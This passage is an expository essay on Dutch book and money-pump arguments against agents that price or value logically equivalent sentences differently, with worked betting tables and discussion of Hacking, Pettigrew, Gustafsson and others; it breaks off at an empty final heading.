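# Money pumps against agents that value logically equivalent sentences differently

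## Prices on sentences and the basic sure-loss argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at its own prices, that together lose the agent money in every case considered. Philosophers and statisticians use the idea to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which require logically equivalent sentences to have the same probability. Real reasoners often violate this requirement. Someone who would bet at even odds on a claim may want different odds on a convoluted restatement of it, perhaps because they have not worked out that the two are equivalent, or perhaps because they care about the wording. According to the classical argument, an opponent who sees the equivalence can then take their money with certainty. But some equivalences take a great deal of computation to find, and how far the threat of a sure loss can force an agent to price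 equivalent sentences alike depends on how one accounts for that computation.

### Sentences, shares and prices

A *sentence* here is any expression in English or a formal language that is either true or false. The Greek letters φ (phi) and ψ (psi) stand for sentences; φ might be "The bridge will open in May". Two sentences are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same logically possible cases. In classical logic, which most of the literature assumes, φ is therefore equivalent to "It is not the case that the bridge will not open in May", or "not not φ" for short. This equivalence does not hold in general in intuitionistic logic, a stricter system for which Brian Weatherson gave a separate Dutch book argument in 2003. Mathematicians also call two sentences equivalent relative to a theory (a set of axioms, such as those of arithmetic) if the axioms allow a proof of each from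 the other.

Decision theorists connect opinions with money by imagining a market in sentences. A *share* in a sentence is a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. An agent's *price* for a sentence is the amount at which it will buy or sell a share. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these prices as probabilities, so a price of 50 cents is a probability of 50%. A *price gap* is the difference between an agent's prices for two logically equivalent sentences.

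### A ten-cent book

Suppose an agent prices φ at $0.50 and "not not φ" at $0.60. The bookie (the literature's term for the adversary who proposes the bets) buys a share in φ from the agent and sells the agent a share in "not not φ".

| Agent's net result | φ is true | φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a share in φ for $0.50 | $0.50 − $1.00 = −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Buys a share in "not not φ" for $0.60 | $1.00 − $0.60 = +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
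| Both trades together | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The bookie gains the ten cents that the agent loses, and needs no opinion about the bridge. Let the agent's prices for two equivalent sentences be *p* and *q*, with *q* the higher, and let *v* be 1 if the sentences are true and 0 if they are false. The agent gains *p* − *v* from its sale and *v* − *q* from its purchase. The sum is *p* − *q*, a loss equal to the price gap. The two *v*'s cancel because equivalent sentences have the same truth value, and this is the only step that uses logic.

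The agent considers each trade fair. It assigns φ a probability of 0.5, so selling φ for $0.50 has an expected value of zero. It assigns "not not φ" a probability of 0.6, so buying that sentence for $0.60 also has an expected value of zero. The agent therefore values the two trades together at zero, although together they lose ten cents.

A spread between buying and selling prices gives the agent some protection. If it buys at four cents less than the prices above and sells at four cents more, it sells φ for $0.54 and buys "not not φ" for $0.56, so its loss falls to two cents. With a margin of five cents on each side, it loses nothing.

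The *money pump* is closely related. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a university dean who has three contracts on his desk. The new recruit prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the recruit is back at the original contract and $60 poorer.

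An agent with a price gap can lose money without such a circle of preferences. If it holds a share in φ, it will pay ten cents to exchange that share for one in "not not φ", which pays the same dollar in the same cases. A bookie can't profit by reversing the exchange, because the agent would want its ten cents back. To make more than ten cents, the bookie has to trade more pairs, and a thousand pairs bring in $100.

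### Coherence

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence under discussion. Prices are *coherent* relative to a set of worlds if they match some probability distribution over those worlds. The distribution gives each world a weight of zero or more, the weights add up to 1, and the price of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. If the set contains only logically possible worlds, equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so coherent prices for them must be equal.

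The same result follows from the usual axioms of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets them out, no probability is negative, logical truths have probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. If φ and ψ are equivalent, exactly one of φ and "not ψ" is true in any possible case, so their probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities of ψ and "not ψ" also sum to 1, so φ and ψ have the same probability. The more truths the second axiom covers, the more price gaps it forbids. Some authors apply it only to tautologies, the truths that hold by virtue of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone, while others extend it to all logical truths or even to all necessary truths.

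According to the Dutch Book theorem, prices that violate the axioms always allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss to one side. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that prices obeying the axioms allow no such set if the number of bets is finite. The converse holds because, at coherent prices, the agent's net gain from any finite set of bets, averaged over the worlds by their weights, is zero, so it cannot be negative in every world. Without the converse, an agent would have little reason to close its price gaps, because it might face a sure loss either way.

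### The argument in numbered steps

For equivalent sentences, the classical argument runs as follows.

1. An agent's prices commit it to buying or selling shares at those prices, in whichever direction the bookie chooses.
2. If the agent finds each of several bets acceptable, the bookie may combine them, and the value of the combination is the sum of the values of its parts.
3. If the agent's prices for two equivalent sentences differ, then selling the cheaper share and buying the dearer one loses money in every case.
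4. It is irrational to have commitments that lose money in every case.
5. So a rational agent has equal prices for equivalent sentences.

If the agent actually posts prices, premise 1 is true by the definition of a price. It becomes doubtful when the argument is about beliefs. A person can be 60% confident of something and still decline to bet on it, and much of the philosophical dispute is about the step from confidence to betting.

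Combining bets requires an assumption about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two wagers but would refuse to take both, because losing both means walking home. The ten-cent book avoids this problem because its two trades hedge each other completely. Nobody could refuse the pair for fear of a large loss, so the only remaining reason to refuse is having noticed the small, certain loss.

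According to the encyclopedia, the general argument for the probability axioms is "far from cogent" as a proof that people with incoherent beliefs are irrational, since such people may never meet a bookie, may refuse to bet, or may even profit from the trades. But the encyclopedia says the argument does establish a defect in how they evaluate options, under idealised assumptions about how beliefs affect that evaluation. This more modest conclusion fits the price gap well, because the agent puts two values on one stream of payments whether or not anyone exploits the difference.

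### When the equivalence is hidden

The equivalence between a sentence and its double negation is easy to see. Peirce's law, a theorem of propositional logic, gives a less obvious pair. If *p* → *q* means "if *p* then *q*" and is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, then *p* is equivalent to (*p* → *q*) → *p*, although *q* appears only in the second sentence.

| *p* | *q* | *p* → *q* | (*p* → *q*) → *p* |
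|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | false |

The last column matches the first in every row, so an agent that prices *p* at $0.30 and the longer sentence at $0.45 loses $0.15 per pair through the same two trades as before. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine whether Peirce's law is a tautology. It seems wrong to call the student irrational for being unsure at the start, or for becoming more confident as each row comes out true. Yet the classical argument implies that the student should have been certain before working through the table.

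The demand looks even harsher when sentences are equivalent relative to arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". An agent that has not computed the digit might sensibly price this sentence at $0.10 and "1 + 1 = 2" at $1. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic proves both sentences, so they are equivalent relative to arithmetic and their prices differ by $0.90. If the digit is anything else, the sentence is equivalent to "1 + 1 = 3", which the agent surely prices at zero, and the prices differ by $0.10. A bookie who has computed the digit profits either way. The only safe price for the digit sentence is $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false, so the agent must either know the answer or guess it.

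A *logically omniscient* agent is certain of every logical truth, so it sets equal prices on all equivalent sentences and is protected from every money pump of this kind. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thought it absurd to require logical omniscience but not factual omniscience. The standard theory lets a rational person be ignorant of any ordinary fact, such as how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but treats ignorance of the smallest prime above one million as a failure of rationality.

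Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) mentioned sure loss only in passing, tying it to choices that depend on the form in which the options are offered. Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently and made it central. His *La prévision* (1937) identified degrees of belief with betting rates and called them coherent if they were immune to a Dutch book. By 1950 the statistician I. J. Good had recognised that coherence presupposes unlimited powers of deduction. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 asked for weaker versions of the argument whose demands limited reasoners could meet, and Garrabrant and colleagues offered one in which the adversaries are traders limited to polynomial-time computation.

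### Where the premises come under strain

An agent may price equivalent sentences differently either because it doesn't know they are equivalent or because it knows but still prefers one wording, as a collector might prefer one of two coins with the same face value. These two explanations challenge different premises. In the second case, if the wording is part of what the agent values, counting only dollars misdescribes what it gets from the trade, and premise 4's claim that it has irrationally wasted money needs further defence.

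Premise 3, that the combination loses in every case, depends on which cases count. If they include a case in which "not not φ" is true and φ is false, the two trades no longer form a Dutch book, because in that case the agent keeps the $0.50 from its sale and makes $0.40 on its purchase, a gain of $0.90. Such a case is logically impossible, but an agent that has not done the reasoning cannot tell that it is. Pettigrew, building on Hacking, argues that a choice is irrational only if some alternative is better in every case the agent has not yet ruled out.

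The bookie's knowledge matters to premises 1 and 4. Gustafsson requires that an exploiter not rely on knowledge about what will happen that is unavailable to the agent, because losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. Theorems are an awkward case for this rule because they are available in principle to anyone who can reason but can be out of reach in practice. An agent that suspects the bookie has done the mathematics also has good reason to stop trading at its posted prices, whatever premise 1 commits it to.

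Finally, the difficulty of finding the equivalence determines whether any actual bookie could inflict the loss described in premise 3, and whether it is fair to blame the agent, as in premise 4, for being open to that loss. A truth table with four rows is enough to verify Peirce's law. Each additional letter doubles the number of rows, so a pair of sentences with thirty letters needs more than a billion. For logical truth in general, no mechanical procedure always gives an answer.

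## Differences of belief and differences of desire between equivalent sentences

Showing an agent a proof that φ and ψ are equivalent is a good way to find out why it valued them differently. An *unaware* agent has never seen the equivalence, so it learns it from the proof. An *inattentive* agent knew about the equivalence but didn't use it when setting its values, so it only needs a reminder. A *wording-sensitive* agent has the equivalence in mind and still cares which of the two sentences somebody makes true, so neither a proof nor a reminder will change its values.

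It can be hard to tell whether real people who value equivalent sentences differently differ in their beliefs or their desires about them. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, discuss an experiment in which McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the treatment and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 radiation patients, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths, so that 10 surgery patients die during the treatment and 66 within five years, compared with none and 78 for radiation. Of the people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

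Blume and colleagues model these people as unaware. In their theory an agent takes a list of statements for granted, and the list need not include the statement that 90 patients in 100 survive exactly when 10 in 100 die. But anyone who can subtract knows this, so "inattentive" is probably the better word. José Luis Bermúdez (2022) reports in *Rational framing effects* that people in such experiments typically back-pedal once someone points out the discrepancy, and that showing them both descriptions at once reduces the bias.

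Bermúdez is more interested in wording-sensitive agents, and his main example is Agamemnon. In Aeschylus's play, the king must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, and he prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. He thinks they can be rational when a situation is so complex that each description brings out genuine reasons which the other obscures. The two descriptions aren't quite logically equivalent, since Artemis could have demanded something else. They fit the same act only because of facts that Agamemnon happens to know.

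### Jeffrey's measure of desirability

An agent's price for a sentence measures how likely it thinks the sentence is. How much it wants the sentence to be true is a separate matter, for which Richard Jeffrey proposed a measure in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The *desirability* of a sentence, written Des, is its value as news: how welcome it would be to learn that the sentence is true. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains Jeffrey's central rule as a weighted average over the different ways in which a sentence can be true. If A and B are incompatible, then

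Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is probability.

Let φ again be "The bridge will open in May" and let χ (chi) be "Crossing the bridge will be free". An agent gives "φ and χ" a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10, and it gives "φ and not χ" a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0. Let ψ be the disjunction "φ and χ, or φ and not χ". By the averaging rule, the value of ψ is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. But the agent gives φ a value of 5, even though φ and ψ are logically equivalent. The agent may still give shares of φ and ψ the same price, $0.50, in which case a bookie who deals only in those shares can't take any money from it.

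The extra unit of value might still come from a mistaken belief. If the agent treats the two ways the bridge could open as equally likely whenever it considers φ, it values φ at (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. But its own prices imply that the probability of a free crossing, given that the bridge opens, is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A bookie can exploit this disagreement with a conditional share, which pays $1 if crossing is free and is fully refunded if the bridge doesn't open in May. An agent that thinks the chance of a free crossing is one half will pay $0.50 for the share, and two ordinary trades then guarantee the bookie a profit.

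| Agent's net result | φ and χ | φ and not χ | not φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional share for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Sells a share in "φ and χ" for $0.20 | −$0.80 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Buys half a share in φ for $0.25 | +$0.25 | +$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| All trades together | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Alternatively, the agent's beliefs may be fine while its method of valuing sentences varies. Logicians who study preference often start from a ranking of possible worlds and then "lift" it to a ranking of sentences. One method is Jeffrey's weighted average. Another is to take the midpoint between a sentence's best and worst worlds, which also gives φ a value of 5. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026) uses lifting to explain an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People's choice between two programmes for saving 600 lives depended on whether the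 descriptions mentioned survival or death. On this account, they ranked the worlds in the same order throughout (everyone survives, then 200 survive, then nobody does), and the description changed only how they lifted that ranking. Finally, the agent may like φ better as a sentence, in which case it is wording-sensitive and may be making no error.

Jeffrey's theory rules out all of these agents. His averaging rule gives a value for the disjunction ψ, but getting from there to a value for φ requires replacing ψ with an equivalent sentence. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied axioms for the theory, made that step automatic by attaching values to propositions instead of sentences. Since φ and ψ are true in the same worlds, they express the same proposition and so have a single value. The theory therefore assumes, without argument, that equivalent sentences have equal values.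 Agamemnon must also give his two descriptions the same desirability if he is certain that he follows Artemis's will exactly when he murders his daughter, because all the weight in both averages then falls on the case in which he does both.

Blume and colleagues try to derive the equality from an axiom. Their agent ranks choices written as strings of symbols, such as "if t then a else b", where t is a yes-or-no test of the world. Replacing t with "not not t" makes a different string, and only their *cancellation* axiom forces the agent to be indifferent between the two. The axiom applies to two equally long lists of choices that lead to the same collection of actions under every complete description of the world compatible with the agent's assumptions. If the agent finds each choice on the first list, except the last, at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then it must find the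 last choice on the second list at least as good as the last choice on the first. They prove that an agent satisfying this axiom is indifferent between any two choices that are equivalent given its assumptions.

The proof applies the axiom to lists with just one choice each. For such lists, the axiom only states that equivalent choices are equally good, so the proof will not persuade anyone who doubted that. The result is more useful for showing which differences in preference the axiom rules out. Someone who has never accepted that survival and mortality figures are interchangeable can satisfy the axiom while preferring radiation under one description and surgery under the other. Agamemnon accepts that his two descriptions pick out the same act, so he cannot satisfy the axiom while valuing that act differently under each description.

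### Why a preference is harder to pump than a price gap

In the ten-cent book, the bookie makes two trades and then waits for the payments to cancel. The agent doesn't have to agree to anything more, or ever learn that the sentences were equivalent. The price gap also disappears once everyone knows whether the bridge has opened, because both shares are then worth the same known amount.

A difference in desire gives the bookie much less opportunity to take the agent's money. Suppose the agent values φ at 5 and ψ at 4, a unit of value is worth $1 to it, and it holds a contract in which a builder promises to make ψ true. For 50 cents, the bookie offers to replace this with a promise to make φ true. The agent accepts, since the swap is worth $1 to it. But now it has the contract it prefers, and the bookie has no further swap to sell it. A preference for φ over ψ alone gives the agent no reason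 to swap back, whereas the recruit with the three professorships wanted every swap in a cycle that returned him to where he started.

The bookie can collect a second time only if the agent agrees, at no charge, that the φ contract it now holds is a ψ contract.

| Step | What the agent takes itself to hold | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A promise to make ψ true | $0.00 |
| Paid swap | A promise to make φ true | $0.50 |
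| Free redescription | A promise to make ψ true | $0.50 |
| Paid swap | A promise to make φ true | $1.00 |

An unaware agent has no reason to accept the redescription without a proof, and the proof removes its reason to pay again. An inattentive agent is the most vulnerable, because it remembers the equivalence when it thinks about what it owns but forgets it when it thinks about what it wants. A wording-sensitive agent won't accept the redescription for free. It paid for a contract that promises φ, and a contract that promises ψ is worth a dollar less to it, so it will want a dollar in compensation.

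The same missing step protects Agamemnon. A trader could in principle charge him to move from "murdering his daughter" to "failing his fleet", and again to move from there to "following Artemis's will". But no preference of his takes him from "following Artemis's will" back to "murdering his daughter", and for this reason Bermúdez denies that quasi-cyclical preferences form a circle. (Agamemnon can also sacrifice Iphigenia only once, which would limit the trader's income.)

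Sometimes someone else controls the wording. If the agent cares what the local newspaper calls the bridge, a bookie who owns the newspaper can repeatedly change the name and charge the agent for changing it back. This does not show that the agent's preference is irrational, since a vandal who runs a window-cleaning business can exploit a reasonable preference for clean windows in the same way.

### Can an agent with a memory pay twice?

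Suppose an inattentive agent has paid 50 cents for a φ contract, has accepted the redescription, and now faces the second paid swap. Whether it has reason to refuse depends on what it remembers. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, remembering the first payment is no reason to refuse, because the money is gone whatever the agent does next, and a rational choice depends only on what it can still get. But remembering that its contract already promises φ does give it a reason, because this is a fact about its current holdings, not a sunk cost, and it shows that the second swap would exchange φ for φ.

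The agent could instead adopt a plan never to pay twice. Gustafsson objects to this sort of resolve. If the agent still prefers to swap when the second offer comes, keeping to the plan means acting against its own preference. If the plan has changed its preference, the money-pump argument has succeeded, because the agent could avoid the pump only by giving up the preference that the argument criticizes.

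Foresight also reduces the agent's loss. Suppose the agent knows from the start that the bookie will offer two paid swaps with a redescription in between. It can predict that it will accept the second swap whether or not it accepts the first, since by then it will regard its holding as ψ. Accepting both swaps would cost $1, while accepting only the second would cost 50 cents and leave it with the same contract, so it refuses the first.

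Gustafsson describes an "upfront" pump for agents with truly cyclic preferences. It works even on agents with foresight, because they pay at the first offer to avoid the later ones. A two-offer version works on an agent whose values follow whatever description it heard last. Suppose the agent holds the φ contract, which it values at 5, and values some other contract at 4.50. The bookie offers to go away for 20 cents. If the agent refuses, the bookie will describe its holding as a promise to make ψ true and offer the other contract in exchange. The agent predicts that it would accept, because it would then value its holding at only 4. So at the start it is choosing between the φ contract minus 20 cents, worth 4.80, and the other contract, worth 4.50. It pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept its contract for nothing by refusing both offers.

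Here the agent pays the bookie to leave because it foresees that it would accept the exchange. A reliable memory still protects it. An agent that will keep thinking of its contract as a promise to make φ true would turn down the exchange, and since it knows this in advance, it has no reason to pay.

### Does the swap give the agent anything it wants?

Even a single payment looks foolish if the agent got nothing for it. Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent is otherwise rational and knows in advance what choices it faces. He defines a *final outcome* as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about the wording of a contract, then a φ contract and a ψ contract lead to different final outcomes, so the agent that paid 50 cents bought something it didn't have before.

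*Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022), a reply to Bermúdez, recommends counting the descriptions themselves among the things people choose. One can then accept that people are sometimes rational to care about descriptions and still hold that equivalent descriptions of an option deserve equal value. For example, even if φ and ψ are equivalent, "The builder makes φ true under a contract that says φ" is not equivalent to "The builder makes ψ true under a contract that says ψ". On this view, an agent that cares about wording does value equivalent sentences equally. It only seemed not to because φ and ψ left out the contract's wording, which was part of what it wanted.

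But this defence would excuse anybody. The recruit who paid the dean $60 could say that a full professorship after three swaps is different from one after none, and that he wanted the former. To block such replies, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if a rational agent must be indifferent between them. The philosopher John Broome instead distinguishes two outcomes if and only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other. When two outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality forbids both preference and indifference, Gustafsson's principle treats them as different and Broome's treats them as the same, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

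On either principle, whether the agent paid for nothing depends on whether a rational agent may care which of φ and ψ it gets. The money pump was supposed to settle that question, so it cannot show that preferences between equivalent sentences are irrational unless we already have some other reason to think they are.

Such reasons are easy to find in some cases and hard in others. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather flip a coin than give the treat directly to either child. Once the coin has landed for Abigail, the mother prefers giving her the treat. Gustafsson grants that "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes, because fairness is worth caring about. He rejects valuing, for its own sake, either sticking to a past plan or not being money pumped, and he acknowledges that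 this rejection goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

Preferences about wording range between these extremes. A politician who would pay to have a ballot say "inheritance tax" rather than "death tax" has an excellent reason, because the wording may affect how people vote, and that effect can easily be included in the description of the outcome. It is much harder to think of a reason to prefer φ to "not not φ" in a contract that nobody else will ever read. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that someone who intends one thing need not intend everything logically equivalent to it. (Logicians call an attitude *hyperintensional* if it can differ between logically equivalent sentences.) Their argument makes sensitivity to wording seem less eccentric, but someone who intends φ and not an equivalent sentence ψ may still be unwilling to pay to get one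 rather than the other.

### Ramsey's remark and the divided mind

Frank Ramsey thought that incoherent beliefs had a more basic problem than lost money. He first called it "absurd" for someone's choices to depend on how the options were worded, and only then briefly mentioned sure loss. Brian Skyrms thought this order mattered, and read the sure loss as a symptom of an existing fault.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops Skyrms's reading and calls the fault *divided-mind inconsistency*, which means giving one thing two different evaluations at the same time, when both guide choice. The bookie only dramatises this fault by selling the thing to the agent at the higher value and buying it back at the lower. So it doesn't matter much that real people seldom meet bookies, or that they might refuse the bets. Armendt adds that the inconsistency may be minor,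 that the agent may have good reason to tolerate it, and that it is a flaw in a set of judgments which need not make the person who holds them blameworthy.

The diagnosis of a divided mind depends on whether the agent really has evaluated one thing twice. This is easy to establish for bets, because Armendt stipulates that a bet's value lies entirely in its payoffs and not in the truth of the sentence it is about. An agent that prices bets on equivalent sentences differently therefore has a divided mind. The stipulation is reasonable for studying belief, but it excludes wording-sensitive agents from the start. If an agent values φ being true more than ψ being true, it is disputed whether the agent has evaluated one thing or two, so the diagnosis faces the same difficulty as the money pump.

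Frederic Schick raised the best-known objection to arguments of both kinds in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). He pointed out that the value of a combination need not be the sum of the values of its parts. An agent that has already made one bet may value the next one differently, and so may decline the last trade needed to complete the book. Armendt agrees that this matters when the argument is meant to show that the probabilities of two incompatible sentences, p and q, sum to the probability of "p or q". A pair of bets on p and q pays the same as a single bet on "p or q", so consistency requires the agent to value the pair and the single bet equally, but consistency alone doesn't require it to value the pair at the sum of what it would pay for each bet separately.

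Armendt replies that the argument concerns values an agent holds at a single time, so it doesn't matter that one bet may change how the agent values the next. He also suspects that people who resist adding up values are usually worried about large losses. If so, they should already have objected to the argument's earlier assumption that the odds an agent accepts don't depend on the size of the bet. He concedes that this reply does not cover agents who value a package at more than the sum of its parts.

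Schick's objection does little to defend an agent that prices two equivalent sentences differently, since an agent that avoids the loss by valuing the two trades as a package has still put two prices on the same thing. The objection is stronger against the money pump on preferences, which takes place over time and works only if the agent finds each swap as attractive after it has paid as it did before.

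The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that Dutch books and money pumps both exploit agents who decide on each offer separately instead of considering the whole series together. He assumes, however, that the victim is competent in logic and mathematics. His diagnosis fits an inattentive agent, which could avoid the loss by considering both trades together. An unaware agent could study both trades together for any length of time and still accept them, because it would have to rule out the case in which φ is true and ψ is false before it could see that the trades lose money in every case.

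## Which possibilities a sure loss must cover

The ten-cent book guarantees a loss only if we exclude the case in which "not not φ" is true and φ is false. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed including such logically impossible cases until the agent has ruled them out.

### Hacking's change to the axioms

Hacking's article, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, opens with the statistician L. J. Savage's complaint that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to fully obey the theory of probability, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

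Hacking responded by weakening the axioms. In one standard form, the axioms state that a sentence has probability 1 if its negation is not logically possible, and that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B if "A and B" is not logically possible. Hacking replaced "logically possible" with "personally possible", and counted a sentence as personally possible for anyone who doesn't know it to be false.

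His notion of knowledge is deliberately narrow. As Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, a person can know *p*, know "if *p* then *q*", and know how to draw the inference, yet not know *q*, because they haven't put the two together. Without this allowance, logical omniscience would return, because in some formal systems every truth of first-order logic follows from the axioms by repeated use of this one inference. Anyone who knew the axioms would then count as knowing all the rest.

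Mathematics has real examples of the ignorance that Hacking wanted to permit. The axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other standard axioms of set theory. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) finds it implausible that people were irrational to have different degrees of confidence in the three before anyone had proved them equivalent.

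### Personally possible worlds

Pettigrew restated Hacking's idea in terms of worlds. Under the Dutch book argument, a set of bets is irrational because refusing them would leave the agent better off in every world, so the verdict depends on which worlds count. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, even one at excellent odds on a fair coin.

It would also be too strict to call a loss sure whenever it occurs in every world that respects the true identities of people and things. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who doesn't know this might price "Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker" at $0.50 and "Ture was a protégé of Ella Baker" at $0.30. A bookie can make a certain 20 cents by trading the two shares with them, but they have only failed to learn a biographical fact. Pettigrew thinks logical ignorance should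 be treated the same way, because he understands rationality as doing one's best with limited resources, judged from one's own limited point of view.

A *personally possible world* is an assignment of truth values that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, even if it is logically impossible. For someone who has never seen Euclid's proof, these worlds might include one where the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Hacking defines these worlds by what the agent knows. Pettigrew does not, since one might doubt that people have all-or-nothing states such as knowledge in addition to degrees of confidence. His theory only requires that each world assign true or false to every sentence the agent prices, like a row in a truth table.

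### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that applies to any set of worlds, including impossible ones. For a world *w* and a sentence φ, let *v*<sub>*w*</sub>(φ) be 1 if φ is true in *w* and 0 if it is false. An agent's prices for a finite list of sentences escape a sure loss exactly when they are coherent relative to the worlds that count. Each price is then a weighted average of truth values,

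price of φ = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> λ<sub>*w*</sub> × *v*<sub>*w*</sub>(φ)

where λ<sub>*w*</sub>, the weight of world *w*, is the same for every sentence φ on the list. Pettigrew calls the resulting norm *Personal Probabilism*: an agent's prices should be a weighted average of the truth values in its personally possible worlds.

For two sentences, a square shows why the theorem holds. The agent's prices are a point in the square, with the price of φ on the horizontal axis and the price of "not not φ" on the vertical axis. Each world is the corner given by its truth values. If only worlds where the sentences agree count, the weighted averages of their corners form the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Prices on the diagonal are safe from a sure loss because the agent's gains and losses, weighted the same way, average to zero over those worlds.

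The point (0.50, 0.60) lies off the diagonal. A straight line can always separate such a point from the weighted averages, and the direction perpendicular to that line gives the bookie's trades. Here the direction is (1, −1), so the bookie buys one share in φ and sells one share in "not not φ", as in the ten-cent book. The same method works with more sentences, though the drawing then has more dimensions.

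Another argument for the norm uses accuracy instead of betting. It measures a price list's error in a world by adding up the squared differences between prices and truth values. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for this measure and many others, a price list fails to be a weighted average exactly when some other list has a smaller error in every world. Pricing both sentences at $0.55 gives an error of 0.405 if both are true and 0.605 if both are false, compared with 0.41 and 0.61 for the original prices. But if only "not not φ" is true, the original prices do better, with an error of 0.41 against 0.505. An agent that hasn't ruled out this world therefore has no guarantee that changing its prices would make them more accurate.

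### The ten-cent book with four worlds open

Suppose the agent has not noticed any connection between φ and "not not φ". Four worlds are then possible for the agent, and its prices satisfy Personal Probabilism, as the weights below show.

| World | Weight | Agent's net result from the ten-cent book |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.5 | −$0.10 |
| Only φ true | 0 | −$1.10 |
| Only "not not φ" true | 0.1 | +$0.90 |
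| Both false | 0.4 | −$0.10 |

The worlds in which φ is true have a total weight of 0.5, and those in which "not not φ" is true have 0.6, matching the two prices. The agent's average result is −$0.05 + $0.09 − $0.04 = $0, so from its own point of view it has made a fair bet, at long odds, that the two sentences differ in truth value.

Any other prices between $0 and $1 would also avoid a sure loss, because the four worlds are the corners of the square and every point inside it is a weighted average of them. But pricing another sentence can restrict these prices, even if the agent still treats all four worlds as possible. The price gap equals the weight on "only 'not not φ' true" minus the weight on "only φ true", so it can't be larger than the total weight on worlds in which the sentences differ. Suppose the agent also understands the sentence "φ and 'not not φ' have the same truth value"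 and prices it at $0.95. That leaves a weight of only 0.05 on those worlds, so if the price gap is more than $0.05, the bookie can guarantee a profit by adding a third trade.

| Agent's net result | Both true or both false | Only φ true | Only "not not φ" true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-cent book | −$0.10 | −$1.10 | +$0.90 |
| Buys a share in "same truth value" for $0.95 | +$0.05 | −$0.95 | −$0.95 |
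| All trades together | −$0.05 | −$2.05 | −$0.05 |

An agent that strongly suspects an equivalence must therefore keep its price gap small, even before it sees a proof.

Suppose the agent then learns that φ implies "not not φ". This removes the world in which only φ is true. The original prices are still a weighted average of the other three, but pricing φ above "not not φ" would now guarantee a loss. If the agent also learns the converse, the only worlds left are those in which the sentences agree, so only equal prices are safe.

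De Finetti's theorem doesn't determine what the new common price should be. According to Pettigrew, an agent that plans in advance how it will respond to what it learns avoids a sure loss over time only if a single set of weights yields both its old prices and its planned ones. To get the planned prices, the agent drops the worlds it has ruled out and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. With the weights in the table, learning the equivalence moves both prices to 0.5 / 0.9, or about $0.56. Weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 would have given the same starting prices but a common price of $0.60. Over all the weights that fit the starting prices, the common price can be anything from about $0.56 to $1. The midpoint of the starting prices, $0.55, is just outside this range.

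### Can anyone violate the norm?

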